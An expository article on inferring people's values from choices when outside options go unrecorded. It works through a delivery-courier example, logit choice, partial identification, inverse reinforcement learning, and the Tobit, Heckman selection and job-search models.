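# Inferring values from choices when the outside options are not observed

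## Values, choices and what the observer does not see

Revealed preference is a method for inferring what people value from what they choose. If someone takes one thing when they could have had another, they presumably value it at least as much, so an observer with enough choices on record can build a fairly detailed picture of a person's values without asking any questions. Economists use the method to estimate what commuters would pay for a faster train, or what workers want from a job. Computer scientists use a closely related method to give a machine its goals, by recording how a person does a task and inferring what that person was trying to achieve. Both fields compare what people chose with the options they passed up, but records usually contain much better information about the choices than about the alternatives.

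Suppose a delivery app offers a food courier a job at $9 and the courier declines. A minute later the app offers the same trip at $14, and the courier accepts. Couriers on the big platforms can be selective in this way because they see the platform's payment and the customer's tip before they commit, according to *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (2025). They often see a range of nearby orders at once, as *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) notes. The company that runs the app can log all of this, but it has no record of the $10 order for a shorter trip that was waiting in a rival app on the same phone.

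Many delivery workers use more than one app, though how many depends on what one counts. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022), estimated that 56.3% of the couriers who worked in the city in late 2021 had accounts with several apps, but that couriers spent only 17.7% of their working time connected to more than one. In Seattle, 14.3% of delivery workers did jobs for at least two of the five largest companies in the second quarter of 2025. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards, in *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), got that figure by matching ZIP codes and five digits of each phone number across files that the law required the companies to provide. Even with those files, the office could not work out workers' total hours across apps, and a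 company with only its own log has less information than either city had.

The *latent value* of a job is what it is worth to the courier after accounting for pay, fuel, time and effort, and no observer sees it directly. The *outside option* is whatever the courier can do instead of taking any of the recorded jobs, such as working for the rival app or going home. The *reservation value* is the value of that outside option, and so the least a job must be worth for the courier to accept it. The *feasible set* contains all the alternatives available to the courier, and the *choice set* contains the ones the courier compared. An order on the rival app is in the feasible set if the courier could take it, but it is in the choice set only if the courier had that app running and looked.

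In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues estimated Uber drivers' reservation values hour by hour. They expressed these as reservation wages, the lowest hourly earnings at which a driver will work. The researchers estimated that drivers who could choose their hours freely earned more than twice the surplus (pay above the reservation wage) that they would have earned under less flexible arrangements. A driver's reservation wage measures the value of the best alternative to driving for Uber, whether that was sleep, childcare or driving for another company.

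### The inference and the set it needs

In this invented example, the trip on the first app costs the courier $4 in fuel, time and effort, so the job is worth $10 when it pays $14 and $5 when it pays $9. The rival's order pays $10 and the trip costs $3, so it is worth $7. Going home is worth $4.

Write $v(d)$ for the latent value of an alternative $d$, and $C$ for the choice set. Revealed preference then amounts to one line:

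$$d \text{ chosen from } C \;\Longrightarrow\; v(d) \ge v(c) \text{ for every } c \in C$$

An observer who does not know $C$ cannot use the line. When the courier turned down $9, the choice set held that job, the rival's order and going home, so an observer can conclude only that something else in the set was at least as good as the job. The company does not know about the rival's order. It assumes the courier chose between the job and going home, and concludes that the courier would rather go home than deliver for $9. The job was worth $5 to the courier and going home was worth $4, so the company has the ranking backwards even though the courier chose sensibly and the log is accurate.

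Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, describe two extremes. If the choice set contains every feasible option, the choice shows that the person prefers what they chose to every other feasible option. If the choice set has only one member, the person would have ended up with it whatever their values were, so the observer learns nothing about those values. In between, the outcome depends on both the values and the set. The set may be a fact that nobody recorded, such as which colleges admitted a student, or it may be only the options the person considered, because their attention was limited.

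Choice sets with only one option occur in practice. *Managing Multihoming Workers in the Gig Economy* (Allon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies ride-hailing drivers in New York, using a model in which a driver must accept whatever passenger the platform assigns. Under that rule, completed rides contain no information about which rides drivers like, however many there are. The informative choices come between rides, when a driver can stay with the platform, switch to its competitor or quit for the day.

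An outside option that the observer does not see can also change behaviour a great deal. Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026), in *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, combined randomised pay experiments among Uber drivers with a natural experiment in access to a competitor. Access to the competitor nearly doubled the elasticity of drivers' labour supply to Uber, which is the percentage change in their work for Uber when its pay changes by one per cent. An analyst who did not know which drivers had this access could easily conclude that the more responsive drivers simply care more about money.

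### Choices that vary from day to day

So far the courier has been perfectly predictable. Real people facing the same recorded offers do different things on different days, and a model in which the best alternative always wins cannot account for that. The standard repair is the *random utility model*, which economists associate above all with Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. It splits what an alternative is worth at a given moment into two parts,

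$$u_j = v_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the part the analyst tries to estimate and $\varepsilon_j$ is a shock that the chooser knows about and the analyst does not: a sore knee, a restaurant with a rude manager, a street the courier likes. The chooser still takes the alternative with the highest $u_j$. To the analyst, who sees only part of the reasons, the choice looks random.

To get from there to a formula, the analyst has to say how the shocks are distributed. If they are independent across alternatives and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with a common scale $\sigma$, then the probability of choosing $j$ from the choice set $C$ comes out as

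$$P(j \mid C) = \frac{\exp(v_j/\sigma)}{\sum_{k \in C} \exp(v_k/\sigma)}.$$

This is the *softmax choice rule*, which economists call logit. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the chooser almost always takes the alternative with the highest $v$. As $\sigma$ grows, the choice probabilities become closer to equal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the extreme value assumption restrictive but say it is popular because it is convenient. Other natural candidates, such as normally distributed shocks, yield no such formula and need much more computation.

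The denominator now includes the choice set, so leaving out an option causes an error that one can calculate. Let $\sigma$ be $3. The courier accepts the $14 job 66.5% of the time when the rival's order and going home are also available. The company believes that going home was the only alternative, so it multiplies $\sigma$ by the logarithm of the odds of acceptance and infers that the job is worth $2.06 more to the courier than going home, when the true gap is $6.

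The company's figure is still useful, because it measures the outside option correctly even though the company mislabels it. A job worth $10 with a margin of $2.06 implies an outside option worth $7.94, which is what the courier can expect, on average, from the better of the rival's order and going home once the shocks are included.

The rule also implies that the odds between two jobs on the first app depend only on the values of those two jobs, whatever else the courier was looking at, because the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other. This relies on the shocks being independent, which no log can confirm when part of the choice set is missing. Suppose one of the two jobs and the rival's order both end in a neighbourhood the courier sometimes feels like visiting. On those days the rival's order draws choices mainly from that job and hardly any from the other, so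 the analyst will underrate the job that ends there.

Researchers disagree about what the shocks represent. Economists usually treat them as reasons that the analyst cannot see, which makes them part of what the chooser values. Robotics researchers commonly use the same formula to describe a person who tries to pick the best alternative but sometimes slips. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, but they lead to different estimates of how well off the courier is, because a sore knee makes the job itself worse and a slip of the thumb does not.

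### Point identification and partial identification

Suppose again that there are no shocks, and that the courier's values stay constant for a year. The app only ever offers the trip at $9 or $14, and the courier always refuses $9 and always takes $14. A refusal shows only that the job's value is below a threshold. If the company knew the threshold, it could use standard tools such as the Tobit model, but here the threshold is what it has to infer. The company knows that the trip costs $4, so it can place the reservation value between $5 and $10. More offers at those two prices would not narrow the range.

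Economists call this *partial identification* because even unlimited data of this kind would narrow the possible answers without reducing them to one. The *identified set* contains every answer compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. If the app instead offers the trip at every price, the refusals stop at $11 and the reservation value must be $7. This is *point identification*, since only one answer remains.

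The reservation value of $7 is the value of the better of going home and the rival's order, so going home is worth at most $7. If the company also assumes that going home is worth at least nothing, the identified set runs from $0 to $7. That set is *sharp*, meaning that the data cannot rule out any value in it. Whichever of these values were the true one, a rival order worth $7 would have produced exactly the same log. The company can get a single figure of $7 by assuming that there was no rival order. The extra precision comes entirely from that assumption, because the log is the same either way. Going home is actually worth $4, so the single figure is wrong, while the identified set contains the true value.

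The example also assumes that the company knows the $4 cost. If it didn't, it could infer from refusals below $11 only that the cost and the reservation value add up to $11. More generally, choices depend on differences in value, so adding $100 to the value of every option would not change any of the courier's decisions. Analysts therefore fix one value by convention, a step called *normalisation*, and often set the outside option to zero. Jopson, Manenti and colleagues (2026), in *Multihoming and Platform Choice in Online Food Delivery*, did something similar with a survey of delivery riders in the Philippines. They set the coefficients for working with a single app to zero and interpreted the estimates for using several apps relative to that baseline.

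Normalising the value of the outside option to zero is harmless as long as people remember it has been done. Under this normalisation, the $14 job has a measured value of $3. If the rival raises its pay by $2, the measured value falls to $1, although neither the job nor the courier has changed.

### Values that play out over time

A courier might take a poorly paid job because it ends beside a busy row of restaurants. Explaining that choice means looking past the job itself, and for this both economists and computer scientists use a framework called a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at a given moment, such as the courier's location and the time of day. An *action* is something the courier can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ is a numerical score for taking action $a$ in state $s$,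 and the *discount factor* $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. The chooser follows the policy that makes the expected discounted total as large as possible:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The New York drivers fit this description well. In the model that Allon and colleagues use, the state includes the driver's location and the current 20-minute interval, the actions are staying, switching and quitting, and the reward is pay minus a cost of working that differs from driver to driver. They estimate that drivers discount future earnings heavily and react strongly to short-term dips in pay. They could study switching because they combined one platform's private records with public data on ride-hailing trips in the city. The platform's own log shows that a driver signed off, but not whether the driver switched to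 the competitor or stopped working.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour of this kind. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, but economists had been doing nearly the same thing since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at the same softmax formula, in which the value of an action now includes its discounted consequences. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences. Even a complete record leaves the reward function somewhat ambiguous, and missing alternatives add to the ambiguity.

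Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, point out that a person who demonstrates a task to a robot is also choosing from the set of demonstrations they could have given. The robot's designers have to guess what was in that set, and their guess goes into the softmax denominator, the same term from which the company's calculation omitted the rival's order. In simulations, some kinds of wrong guess did no harm on average, while the worst pushed the inferred reward function towards the opposite of the true one.

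When alternatives are missing from the record, an analyst inferring values from choices needs to separate the features of those values that the data determine exactly from those that the data only bound. The analyst also needs to state the assumption behind any figure more precise than the data alone allow.

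## Censoring and truncation at a known threshold

The Tobit model requires a known threshold, which the courier's company did not have. The economist James Tobin introduced the model in 1958 to study how much households spend on durable goods. According to Amemiya's *Tobit Models* (1982), Tobin had data on 735 households, some of which had spent nothing. A straight line relating spending to income fits such data badly because spending cannot fall below zero.

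Tobin supposed that behind each recorded amount $y_i$ there is a latent amount $y_i^*$, which can be negative:

$$y_i^* = x_i'\beta + u_i, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} y_i^* & \text{if } y_i^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ contains the household's characteristics, such as income and age, and $\beta$ contains the weights the analyst wants to estimate. The error $u_i$ represents everything else that affects spending. Tobin assumed that it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every household.

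The zeros are *censored* observations. Each household with a zero is still in the data, but the analyst knows only that its latent amount is zero or less. A *truncated* sample omits such households. The textbook chapter *Censored and truncated models* illustrates the difference with holiday spending. A survey of all households produces a censored sample, since some took no holiday, while a survey of customers at a travel agency produces a truncated one.

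### The likelihood

The likelihood measures how probable the recorded data are for given values of $\beta$ and $\sigma$, and the analyst picks the values that make it largest. For Tobin's model it is

$$L = \prod_{y_i = 0}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i'\beta}{\sigma}\right)\right] \; \prod_{y_i > 0} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - x_i'\beta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of that point.

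If households with identical characteristics have latent spending with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $200, then $x_i'\beta$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 2 in units of $100. A household that spent $200 contributes the height of the normal density at $200 to the likelihood, $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi(0.5) = 0.176$. A household that spent nothing contributes the area at or below zero, $1 - \Phi(0.5) = 0.309$, because any latent amount in that range would have produced zero spending.

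About 69% of these households buy something, and the buyers spend $202 on average. Including the households that spend zero lowers the average to $140. Both averages are well above the latent mean of $100 because neither includes negative amounts.

### Working back to the latent mean

Write $\mu$ for the latent mean. The average among buyers is

$$E[y \mid y > 0] = \mu + \sigma\,\lambda\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}.$$

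Statisticians call $\lambda$ the *inverse Mills ratio*. It is the number of standard deviations that removing the lower tail adds to the mean. In the example, $\lambda(0.5) = 0.352/0.691 = 0.509$, so the buyers' average is $1 + 2 \times 0.509 = 2.02$.

An analyst who has only the records can recover $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the share of buyers and the buyers' average. If 69.1% of a normal distribution lies above zero, zero is half a standard deviation below the mean, so $\mu = 0.5\sigma$. The buyers' average is then $(0.5 + 0.509)\sigma$. That average is 2.02 in the records, so $\sigma$ must be 2 and $\mu$ must be 1.

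The same two steps work when households differ. The analyst first estimates each household's probability of buying with a probit regression, which uses the normal curve to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst then regresses the buyers' spending on their characteristics and on $\lambda$. Maximising Tobin's likelihood combines the two steps and makes better use of the data.

### Why ordinary regression flattens the slope

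Suppose that an analyst ignores all this and runs an ordinary regression of recorded spending on income, with the zeros included. Let $\beta$ now stand for the weight on income alone, and let $z = \mu/\sigma$. Average recorded spending at a given income is the probability of buying times the buyers' average:

$$E[y \mid x] = \Phi(z)\,\mu + \sigma\,\phi(z)$$

Differentiating with respect to income, and using $\phi'(z) = -z\,\phi(z)$, gives

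$$\frac{dE[y \mid x]}{dx} = \beta\,\Phi(z) + \beta z\,\phi(z) - \beta z\,\phi(z) = \beta\,\Phi(z).$$

The slope of recorded spending with respect to income is therefore the true slope multiplied by the probability of buying, which is 0.69 in the example. A household whose underlying spending is far below zero can become much richer without any change in its recorded spending.

An ordinary regression fits one slope to everybody, which averages over these fractions. When the characteristics follow a normal distribution, the fitted slope converges to $\beta$ times the overall share of buyers. Amemiya credits this result to Greene's *On the Asymptotic Bias of the Ordinary Least Squares Estimator* (1981). Dividing the slope by that share would then correct the estimate, but Amemiya warns against relying on this when the characteristics may not be normal.

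The slope is still biased if the analyst drops the zeros. Among buyers alone it is $\beta\,[1 - \lambda(z)(z + \lambda(z))]$, which in the example is 0.49 of the true slope. If the characteristics are normally distributed, every slope shrinks in the same proportion, so an analyst could still learn that one characteristic matters twice as much as another. Without normality, these relative weights can be wrong too. Amemiya cites an example by Arthur Goldberger in which two characteristics both have a true weight of 1 and the regression on positive cases gives 1.111 and 0.887.

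### When the zeros disappear

In a truncated sample, the analyst has to divide each household's density by its probability of being in the sample at all:

$$L_T = \prod_{y_i > 0} \frac{\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - x_i'\beta}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i'\beta}{\sigma}\right)}$$

The household that spent $200 now contributes $0.176/0.691 = 0.255$. Amemiya points out that Tobin's likelihood is the product of this expression and a probit likelihood for whether each household buys. Without the zeros, the analyst loses the probit part and has to infer the share of households that bought nothing from the distribution of the remaining amounts.

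Different populations can be hard to tell apart using a truncated sample. The buyers in the example have a mean of $202 and a standard deviation of $139. A population with a latent mean of zero and a standard deviation of $253 would also produce buyers with a mean of $202, and their standard deviation would be $152. A censored sample would easily distinguish the two populations, because 69% of households buy in the first and 50% in the second. In a truncated sample, the only clue is the slightly different spread among the buyers. If the latent amounts are normal, unlimited data would still distinguish the populations, so the latent mean is point identified, but we now have to use the normality assumption to infer the number of missing households as well as their latent amounts.

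### What a zero stands for

Sometimes a zero or a limit value is a fault in the measurement. Chay and Powell studied earnings differences between black and white Americans using Social Security records, which report earnings only up to the maximum taxable amount. According to Shukla, Shalabh and Dhar (2026), in *Censored Regression Models with Endogeneity*, between 32% and 54% of the records were censored. The workers in the censored records earned more than the limit, and better records would show how much.

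In other data, cases beyond the threshold are missing entirely. Amemiya describes work by Hausman and Wise on the American negative income tax experiments, which admitted only families with earnings below a limit that depended on family size. Because the sample contains no families above the limit, the analysis needs the truncated likelihood.

Tobin's households are a different case, because a recorded zero is what the household actually spent. Economists call this a *corner solution*. In Amemiya's account, a household divides its income between a durable good and everything else, and $y_i^*$ is what it would spend on the durable if there were no lower limit, so that it could even buy a negative quantity. If $y_i^*$ is less than the price of the cheapest model, the household buys nothing.

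It is not obvious what a negative latent amount means. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) repeats an older objection that nobody can say what negative latent earnings would mean. In the case of purchases, a negative latent amount can perhaps serve as an index of how far a household is from buying, but its size in dollars comes from the model.

The choice between these readings also affects which quantity an analyst should use. *Set-Valued Control Functions* (2024) considers the effect of training hours on a later outcome. The outcome depends on the recorded zero if people chose zero hours, but on their true hours if the record cut those off. Similarly, a shop forecasting its sales to the households in the example should use the $140 average, while someone trying to infer how much the households want the goods should use the $100.

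### The assumptions behind the estimate

Tobin's model requires a threshold that is either known to the analyst or the same for everyone. Amemiya absorbs a common unknown threshold into the constant term. Thresholds that differ between people cause little difficulty if the analyst knows each one, as with earnings limits that depend on family size. If they differ and are unrecorded, as with the courier's reservation value, the model cannot in general be estimated.

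The estimate of the latent mean depends heavily on the assumption of normality. The records show the share of non-buyers and the whole distribution of positive amounts, but not how far below zero the non-buyers' latent amounts are. In the example, normality implies that these amounts average −$128, which lowers the mean from $140 to $100. The same records would be consistent with a latent mean close to $140 if all the non-buyers had been on the verge of buying, or far below $100 if some of them strongly disliked the goods.

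Shukla and colleagues explain that assuming the wrong error distribution in a censored regression can keep the estimates away from the true weights however much data there is. Non-normal errors do much less harm in ordinary regression, where the estimates still converge on the true weights. Analysts can check part of the assumption. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A multiplier bootstrap score test for Tobit specification*, give each censored case the average error that the model implies for it, then test whether the errors average zero across the range of predicted amounts. They stress that passing the test does not prove the model correct. Acerenza, Bartalotti and Veneri (2024), in *Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models*, derive conditions that can detect every observable violation. Neither test can check the distribution below the threshold, which Bandreddi, Zhang and colleagues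 (2026), in *Comparing Tobit and Two-Part Hurdle Models for Semi-Continuous Longitudinal Data*, say is impossible to verify.

Unequal variance can bias the estimate just as badly, especially when the sample omits the zeros. Suppose the latent mean is $100 for every household in the example, but the standard deviation is $100 for half of them and $300 for the other half. An analyst who assumes a single standard deviation, and works back from the share of buyers and their average spending, gets a latent mean of $113. With a truncated sample, maximum likelihood gives about −$290. The mixture has a long upper tail, and a single normal curve can match it only if the curve is very wide and centred well below zero, with the buyers at its far end. Amemiya reports a calculation by Hurd, also for truncated data, in which the true mean was −1 and the estimate converged to −121.

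### Powell's median-based estimator

Powell (1984), in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, avoids both assumptions by using the median. Turning every negative amount into a zero changes the mean, but it leaves the median alone as long as more than half the households buy. Median recorded spending in the example is $100, and it is still $100 when the two halves of the population have different standard deviations. Powell's estimator chooses the $\beta$ that minimises

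$$\sum_i \left|\,y_i - \max(0,\; x_i'\beta)\,\right|.$$

It requires the errors to have a median of zero at every value of the characteristics, but their distribution can otherwise take almost any shape.

However, groups in which fewer than half the households buy contribute almost nothing to the estimate, because their median recorded spending is zero whether their latent median is −$10 or −$1,000. Powell's estimator therefore needs enough cases with a positive latent median, and enough variety among them to separate the effects of different characteristics. *Estimating censored regression models in the presence of nonparametric multiplicative heteroskedasticity* (2000) reports that the estimator has failed in some applications because of this requirement. The estimator can also be awkward to compute, since the usual search methods may stop at a solution that is only locally the best. Its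 estimates for households that rarely buy are extrapolated from the straight line fitted to the others.

### Whether to buy and how much to spend

Powell's method keeps Tobin's assumption that one process determines both whether a household buys and how much it spends. This assumption is questionable because a wealthy household may rarely need a new refrigerator, since the one it has is good, but still spend more than others when it buys one. Tobin's model cannot represent this, because anything that raises the probability of buying must also raise the amount spent.

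Some zeros may not reflect preferences at all. In *Statistical Models for Zero Expenditures in Household Budgets*, Deaton and Irish (1984) considered households that misreport a purchase as zero and households that buy too rarely for a short survey to catch them. A household that buys something once a month has a one-in-four chance of buying it in a given week, and when it does, it buys four weeks' worth. If the chance of a missed purchase is the same for every household, the two explanations fit any set of records equally well, but in this example infrequent buying implies a quarter of the consumption that misreporting does.

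Deaton and Irish then looked for these extra zeros in two-week spending records from 6,837 British households. Tobacco spending fitted Tobin's model. Alcohol and durable goods had fewer zeros than the model predicted, where they had expected more, even though Tobin built the model to explain spending on durables. Dropping the normality assumption hardly changed the result, and they found no convincing explanation for it.

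Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, had already proposed separating the two decisions. In one common version, a probit with weights $\alpha$ governs whether the household buys, and a truncated normal distribution with weights $\gamma$ governs how much it spends:

$$\Pr(y_i > 0) = \Phi(x_i'\alpha), \qquad f(y_i \mid y_i > 0) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - x_i'\gamma}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i'\gamma}{\sigma}\right)}$$

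Tobin's model is the special case in which $\alpha = \gamma/\sigma$. Cragg fitted Tobin's model and three two-part models to data on the demand for durable goods, and Tobin's ranked last.

Bandreddi and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with 1,000 subjects observed five times each. When a separate process generated the zeros and made them more common than Tobin's model allows, Tobin's model overestimated the effect of time on the amounts. When time affected the amounts but not the chance of a zero, Tobin's model underestimated that effect. The two-part model recovered the true values in both situations and also did well on data generated from Tobin's model. However, it has more parameters to estimate and can be unstable when there are few zeros.

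The two-part model can predict which households will buy and how much the buyers will spend. But because it makes no assumption about amounts below the threshold, it gives no estimate of how far the other households were from buying, which also limits its use for inferring values.

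## When the threshold is an unseen alternative

Tobin's households all faced the same threshold, zero. People deciding whether to take a job each have their own threshold, the reservation wage, which wage surveys do not normally record. In the early 1970s the economists Reuben Gronau and James Heckman each ran into this problem while studying married women in the United States, many of whom did no paid work. They had a wage for every woman with a job, but for the others they knew neither what an employer would have paid them nor how much they valued their time at home.

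Let $y_i^*$ be the wage that employers would offer woman $i$, and $r_i^*$ her reservation wage:

$$y_i^* = x_i'\beta + u_i, \qquad r_i^* = z_i'\gamma + v_i$$

The characteristics in $x_i$, such as schooling and experience, affect the offer. Those in $z_i$, such as young children and the husband's income, affect the reservation wage, and some characteristics may belong in both equations. A woman works if $y_i^* > r_i^*$, and the analyst sees $y_i^*$ only if she works. The errors $u_i$ and $v_i$ follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ and covariance $\sigma_{uv}$. The model allows for a covariance because traits that employers value, such as energy or good organisation, may also make a woman's time at home more valuable.

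Among working women with the same characteristics, the average wage is

$$E[y_i \mid \text{works}] = x_i'\beta + \theta\,\lambda(k_i), \qquad k_i = \frac{x_i'\beta - z_i'\gamma}{s}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\sigma_u^2 - \sigma_{uv}}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of $u_i - v_i$ and $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio from Tobin's model. The index $k_i$ is the gap between the average offer and the average reservation wage in units of $s$, and the probability of working is $\Phi(k_i)$.

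The average recorded wage can be higher or lower than the average offer, depending on the covariance between offers and reservation wages. Suppose that offers and reservation wages both average $20, so half the women work. If the two are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of $5, working women earn $22.82 on average. If reservation wages instead have a standard deviation of $10 and a correlation of 0.8 with offers, the average falls to $18.22, because women with good offers tend to have even higher reservation wages and stay at home.

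### Heckman's correction and the excluded variable

Heckman's 1979 correction has the same two steps as the one for Tobin's model, a probit and a regression. The probit now includes all the characteristics in $x_i$ and $z_i$, and estimates $k_i$. The regression is of working women's wages on $x_i$ and $\lambda(k_i)$. The coefficient on $\lambda(k_i)$ estimates $\theta$, and the other coefficients describe the offers made to all women, including those who turned them down.

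The correction works best with an *excluded variable*, which affects whether a woman works but not the wage she would be offered. Suppose having young children is such a variable. Among women with the same schooling and experience, 69% of those without young children work and earn $21.02 on average, while 31% of those with young children work and earn $22.28. $\lambda$ is 0.509 for the first group and 1.141 for the second. Since their average offers are the same by assumption, the whole wage gap of $1.26 comes from selection, and $\theta$ is $1.26/0.632$, or 2. The average offer is therefore $21.02 - 2 \times 0.509$, or $20.

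Without an excluded variable, $\lambda(k_i)$ depends on the same characteristics as the offer, and the regression can separate the two only because $\lambda$ is curved. But the curve is slight. Between $k = -1$ and $k = 1$, where the probability of working rises from 16% to 84%, $\lambda$ falls from 1.53 to 0.29 and stays within 0.11 of a straight line between those points. Its exact shape also comes from assuming that the errors are normal, so the analyst is relying on that assumption in place of an excluded variable.

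Wrongly excluding a variable can also mislead the analyst. If employers offered mothers of young children $19 on average and other women $20, the same calculation would give $20.81 for both groups. The analyst would underestimate the selection and miss the difference in offers.

### Recovering the reservation wage

Heckman's correction recovers what employers would pay. An analyst interested in values also wants to know the reservation wage, which is harder to recover. Nelson (1974), in *Censored Regression Models with Unobserved Stochastic Censoring Thresholds*, derived a likelihood for estimating the wage and reservation wage equations together. In the version he published in 1977, he gave a condition for identifying each equation. The data identify the wage equation if the reservation wage depends on at least one observed characteristic, which may also affect wages. To identify the reservation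 wage as well, the analyst needs either uncorrelated errors in the two equations or a characteristic that affects the offer but not the reservation wage.

A thought experiment shows why the second condition is necessary. If every woman's reservation wage moved halfway towards the wage she would be offered, none of them would change her decision. A woman with an offer of $20 and a reservation wage of $16 would now have a reservation wage of $18, and would still work. A woman with an offer of $20 and a reservation wage of $30 would now have one of $25, and would still stay at home. The records would be exactly the same, even though the reservation wages were different. The same would be true if the reservation wages moved a tenth of the way, or nine tenths.

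Either part of Nelson's second condition rules this out. If experience raises offers but does not affect reservation wages, the halfway version cannot be right, because in it experience raises reservation wages too. If offers and reservation wages have uncorrelated errors to begin with, moving one halfway towards the other makes the errors correlated.

The excluded variable also lets the analyst convert the probit's index into dollars. Suppose a year of experience raises offers by $0.50 and the index by 0.1. If experience does not affect the reservation wage, $s$ must be $5. If a child under three lowers the index by 0.4 without affecting offers, the child must raise the reservation wage by $2. This excluded variable must affect offers but not reservation wages, whereas the one that helps with Heckman's correction must do the opposite.

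Ridder and van Montfort (2001), in *On the Identification of the Censored Regression Model with a Stochastic and Unobserved Threshold*, argued that neither part of the second condition is needed, because joint normality alone identifies everything. They are right about the wage equation. For instance, if nearly everyone accepts a very high offer, the upper tail of recorded wages has the same shape as the upper tail of offers, although they doubted whether anyone could use this in practice. But their theorem cannot be right about the reservation wage, because the halfway reservation wages are also jointly normal with the offers and produce the same records. The proof ends by solving three equations for three unknowns, but one of these equations follows from the other two.

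Nelson tried his method on 750 married women from the 1960 American census. The census had no measure of work experience, so Nelson used age instead. But age may also affect the value of time at home, so he had to assume that the errors were uncorrelated, which he thought doubtful. On that assumption, he estimated that the women's time at home was worth $2.61 an hour on average, against an average potential wage of $1.26, and that a child under three raised the value of time by 44%. Gronau had filled in missing wage offers with the average wages of similar women who worked. When Nelson applied one of Gronau's procedures to the same data, he estimated the value of time at $2.27 and the effect of a young child at 30%.

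Heckman's 1974 model also used the number of hours each woman worked. A woman who can choose her hours freely will work until another hour at home is worth as much to her as another hour's wage, so her hours provide some information about how the value of her time changes. She cannot make this adjustment if her employer offers forty hours or nothing. Nelson pointed out that using hours makes the model more useful but also more dependent on hours being flexible.

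### Offers that nobody accepts

The sample included the women who stayed at home, but data on accepted jobs often omit refused offers, which causes trouble even if everyone has the same reservation wage. In *New Methods for Analyzing Structural Models of Labor Force Dynamics*, Flinn and Heckman (1982) studied unemployed workers who receive offers at random times and take the first one that meets their reservation wage. The analyst sees how long each worker was unemployed and the wage they accepted, but not the offers they refused.

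Suppose that offers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10 and workers refuse anything below $5. The density of accepted wages is

$$f(x \mid x \ge 5) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{10}e^{-x/10}}{e^{-5/10}} = \tfrac{1}{10}e^{-(x-5)/10}, \qquad x \ge 5.$$

This is an exponential distribution that starts at $5. The analyst would see the same distribution if no employer offered less than $5 and workers accepted every offer.

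| | Workers refuse low offers | No low offers exist |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $10 | $15 |
| Share of offers refused | 39% | 0% |
| Offers per month | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Reservation wage | $5 | $5 or less |
| Average accepted wage | $15 | $15 |
| Accepted offers per month | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Only the last two rows are visible in the data. The length of unemployment does not distinguish the two cases, because a worker who gets an offer every month and refuses 39% of them takes just as long to find a job as one who gets fewer offers and accepts the first. The lowest accepted wage does not settle the reservation wage either. It is $5 in both cases, but in the case with no lower offers, workers might have accepted $3 if anyone had offered it.

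Flinn and Heckman call an offer distribution *recoverable* if the accepted wages and the threshold together determine it completely. Without an assumption about its shape, no distribution is recoverable, because the accepted wages contain no information about the shape below the threshold or about how many offers fall there. Assuming that the distribution belongs to a particular family sometimes makes it recoverable. If the analyst knows that offers are exponential and start at zero, the accepted wages in the example imply that workers refused 39% of offers. Normal and lognormal distributions are also recoverable. But the Pareto distribution, a common model for high incomes, is not recoverable when the analyst does not know its lowest wage. This is the same problem as in the exponential example, since the logarithm of a Pareto wage is exponential with an unknown starting point.

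Some quantities do not depend on the missing offers. Write $h$ for the number of acceptable offers per month, $r$ for the reservation wage, $c$ for the monthly cost of searching and $\rho$ for the interest rate. In Flinn and Heckman's model, a worker who searches optimally satisfies

$$c + r = \frac{h}{\rho}\,E[x - r \mid x \ge r].$$

If the reservation wage is $5 in both columns of the table, both imply the same search cost. The data do not identify the rate at which all offers arrive, but they imply that it is at least $h$.

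Flinn and Heckman then estimated a version of the model using 1971 data on young white American men who had finished high school. Assuming that wage offers were exponentially distributed, they found that an offer came every five months and that workers accepted 60% of them. With normally distributed offers, one came every seven and a half months and workers accepted 92%. Both versions imply that a man without a job took about 8.3 months to find one. The normal version fitted the accepted wages better, but they warned that this fit is a weak test, and that no test on such data can check recoverability.

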